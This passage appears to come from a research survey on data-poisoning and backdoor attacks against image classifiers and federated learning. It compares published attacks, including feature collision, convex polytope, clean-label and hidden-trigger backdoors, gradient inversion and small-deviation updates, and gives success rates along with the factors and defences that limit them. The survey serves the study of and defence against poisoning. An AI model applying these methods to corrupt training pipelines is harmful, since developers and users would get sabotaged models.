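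Two further experiments tried to change a dataset's vulnerability. On the Enron data, combining the class-centre and slab filters raised the ratio of separability to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack's damage fell by only a fifth, from 31.9 points to 25.6, so the ratios don't predict the size of the damage. In the other experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from pretrained networks. Better networks separated the classes more clearly, and the damage fell as separation increased, with a correlation of −0.98. They call this test preliminary, and it assumes that nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

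A dataset that withstands several attacks might still be vulnerable to another. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this uncertainty by writing the poisoning, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose exact solution is the worst possible attack. So far they have done this only for small linear models, and each result applies to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data.

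Suya and colleagues discuss the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which applies to targeted attacks. The conjecture is that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n. Inputs that are hard to learn would therefore be easier to attack. But n is usually unknown, so a developer can't readily use the conjecture to measure risk.

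### Published attacks under common conditions

Targeted attacks and backdoors depend heavily on the details of training. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. They averaged most results over 100 trials with randomly chosen targets.

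Two of the attacks aim at a single image. One is feature collision, and the other is convex polytope, the forerunner of bullseye polytope. The other two are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images and adds a small patch, while the hidden-trigger backdoor gives ordinary-looking images the features of a patched one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
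| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training with random flips and crops | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | Already used | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features pretrained on other images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | Already the case | 2% |

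The row with smaller pixel changes shows the trade-off directly, because the attacker's goal and the victim stay the same. When the poisons were made fainter, feature collision and the clean-label backdoor almost stopped working, but convex polytope lost only eight points. Some of the original poisons were conspicuous, including a feature-collision image of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

A trigger also has to go unnoticed when the attacker uses it. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-by-8-pixel patch but only 20% with a 3-by-3-pixel patch.

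An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker knows the exact target image. When the victim model was tested on a mirror image of the target, the feature collision attack succeeded 7% of the time and the convex polytope attack 40%. An attacker who wants a system to misclassify a physical object, such as a particular car, can't know in advance exactly how the photograph will look.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also enlarged the training set while keeping the poison rate at 1%. The attacks responded in different ways:

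| Attack | 5 poisons among 500 images | 500 poisons among 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 46% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 53% |

Convex polytope would rank first and the clean-label backdoor last on a dataset of 500 images, but they would swap places on one of 50,000. The poison rate alone is therefore not enough to compare attacks from papers that used datasets of different sizes.

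In a benchmark that limited every attack to pixel changes of at most 8 levels, the Bullseye polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the victim trained only a last layer on top of a network that the attacker knew. Its success rate fell to 8.5% when the attacker did not know the network, and to 2.3% when the victim trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, however, it succeeded 44% of the time even when the victim trained from scratch.

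With 500 poisons, gradient matching was the most successful attack on models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 45% of the time when the victim used the same type of network as the attacker, 25% with a second type and 8% with a third. Han and colleagues reported 75% for the same attack at the same poison rate and pixel limit, so results for a single method vary considerably between laboratories.

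A poisoning rate of 1% may also be hard to reach. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the images.

### Poisoning at every training step

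All the attackers in that benchmark prepare their poisons before the victim starts training, so they must guess how the model will develop. An attacker who can supply fresh data throughout training can adapt the poisons to the model's current state. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tested how much this helps.

Their attacker knows the model's current parameters and the training method but doesn't see the clean examples in the current batch, so it estimates the batch's gradient from similar clean data. At each step, the attacker computes a gradient that would harm the model, then adjusts a set of images until their average gradient matches it as closely as possible. This second stage borrows from privacy attacks, which reconstruct private training images from their gradients.

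A poisoned image usually can't reproduce a harmful gradient exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while the network in Bouaziz and colleagues' main experiments had 1.6 million parameters, so most gradients don't correspond to any image. An attacker who could send gradients directly wouldn't have this problem. When the researchers allowed this, three kinds of harmful gradient each reduced the network to random guessing at a poison rate of 1%, provided that the developer simply averaged all the gradients.

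With images, only one of the three did severe damage at that rate. Three of four runs broke down completely, even though every poison had valid pixel values. This is far more damage than the one-off attacks on CIFAR-10 by Lu and colleagues did at a 3% ratio, though the networks and training differed.

The 1% figure is the poisoned share of each batch. The attacker makes new poisons for every batch, while the same clean images repeat on every pass through the data. Over the planned 50 passes, the attacker would supply about half as many different poisons as there are clean images.

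The attack worked against stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which takes a small step along each batch's gradient. It failed to ruin the same network under Adam, a popular alternative that rescales the steps and so prevents sudden, very large updates. Under Adam, even a poison rate of 20% lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%. The attack did slow training, and the network took up to 34 passes through the data to reach its best result instead of 4. The optimiser's effect varies between attacks, however. In the one-off tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, replacing Adam with SGD made convex polytope less successful and feature collision slightly more successful.

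Multi-Krum, a filter that keeps the gradients closest to one another, let through more than 90% of the successful attack's poisons at poisoning rates of up to 10%. At rates of 5% or less, it let through almost none of the poisons that pushed the model directly backwards. Passing the filter didn't guarantee harm, and Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall. Bouaziz and colleagues left testing whether a person would find the images odd to future work, but the attack did less damage when they required every poison to stay close to a real image. A developer would also see the accuracy collapse during training, and could limit the harm by going back to the best earlier version of the model.

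Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical for now. Their attacker reads the model's parameters after every training step and supplies new data in response, which few outsiders can do.

### Small deviations that add up

The gradient that caused the collapse comes from research on distributed training, in which many machines compute updates to one model and a server combines them. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an update can be harmful without being far from the others, which most early defences had assumed was impossible.

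Honest machines report slightly different values because each trains on different data. For every parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, using only the data on the machines under their control. All the corrupted machines then report μ + zσ. The attacker picks z so that a few honest values will probably be even further from the mean. With 24 corrupted machines out of 50, for example, z can be as high as 1.75.

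A value one standard deviation from the mean looks unremarkable in a single round. Over many rounds, honest participants' deviations point in different directions and partly cancel, but an attacker's can all point the same way. After 100 rounds, independent deviations of this size typically add up to about 10 standard deviations, while identical ones add up to 100.

Baruch and colleagues corrupted 20% of the machines training a CIFAR-10 network and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. These are the falls in accuracy relative to the clean model's 59.6%:

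| How the server combines updates | Relative fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values of each parameter) | 45% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 52% |
| Krum (keeps the one update closest to its neighbours) | 66% |

The defences made the attack more damaging. Averaging diluted the false updates with the honest ones, whereas Krum could select a false update and discard everything else. But a server can't safely rely on averaging, because a single enormous update would wreck the model.

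The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to greater variation among honest machines' updates on the harder task, since a larger σ lets the attacker make larger changes without being detected. Spread in the clean data helps the attacker here, as it does with linear classifiers.

### Federated learning with realistic participation

In federated learning, the machines that train the model belong to separate people or organisations, called clients. An attacker who controls only a client's data can influence the client's model updates by poisoning that data, but one who breaks into the client's software can send any update.

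Studies of such attacks often assume that the attacker controls 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that controlling 25% of the users of Google's phone keyboard would mean compromising about 250 million devices. They consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who sends false updates. Under plain averaging, the accuracies at those limits were:

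| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False updates did more damage than poisoned data with a tenth as many clients, so an attacker gains a lot from direct access to the updates. But with existing robust methods, including a simple cap on the size of each update, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients corrupted.

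Large systems choose only a few clients for each round, which probably weakens small deviations more than larger ones. If 0.1% of clients are corrupt and the server picks 50 at random, about 95% of rounds include no corrupt clients, so the attacker can't push steadily in one direction. In the experiments by Baruch and colleagues, every corrupted machine took part in every round.

A small loss of accuracy can itself be hard to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a provider whose model reaches 80% may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because real applications often lack a reliable benchmark. Monitoring accuracy is much more likely to reveal a collapse than a model that was slightly worse from the start.

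Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later compared 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*, and described small-deviation attacks as hard to detect but less damaging. But their results depended on the task. The small-deviation attack was among the most effective on MNIST, while cruder attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the update, did better on CIFAR-10. All clients took part in every round of these simulations, which favours an attacker who works gradually over many rounds.

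Some of the defences that Zhang and colleagues describe use a record of earlier rounds. One limits how far an update may differ from the previous round's combined update, and another compares the updates that each client has sent over time. A bias that is undetectable in one round may be detectable in such a record because it recurs.

### How each factor changes the damage

Few of these experiments held the risk of detection exactly constant, so the table uses a fixed filter, pixel limit or set of permitted poisons as the nearest substitute. The directions are less certain where a study had none of these. The table also includes three factors from earlier sections: the type of data, regularisation and the threshold for reaching a bad model.

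| Factor | Effect on achievable damage at fixed detectability | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes further apart relative to their spread | Less | Moderate: theory and seven datasets, nearly all for linear models |
| Wider range of permitted poisons | More | Strong: theory, and tests of several kinds of attack |
| High-dimensional text instead of simple images | More | Moderate: linear classifiers on a few datasets |
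| Higher clean accuracy | No consistent direction | Moderate: clear counterexamples both ways |
| Better pretrained features | Less | Weak: preliminary tests on one task |
| Stronger regularisation | Either direction | Mixed: depends on whether the developer tunes it on clean data |
| Poison ratio below the threshold for a chosen bad model | That model is out of reach, though others may not be | Strong for two-class linear models, weaker for deep networks |
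| Larger training set at the same poison rate | Either direction, depending on the attack | Moderate: four attacks on one image collection |
| Random flips and crops during training | Less | Moderate: all four attacks weakened |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | Usually much less | Strong for one-off attacks on image classifiers |
| Training from scratch instead of adapting a known network | Usually less for attacks that rely on features | Moderate: one benchmark, with an exception |
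| Adam instead of SGD | Less for poisoning at every step, mixed for one-off poisoning | Weak: few attacks and small networks |
| Fresh poisons at every training step | More | Moderate: one study, compared with separate one-off tests |
| False updates instead of poisoned data | More | Strong: direct comparisons in two studies |
| Fewer corrupted clients in federated learning | Less | Strong for attacks on overall accuracy |
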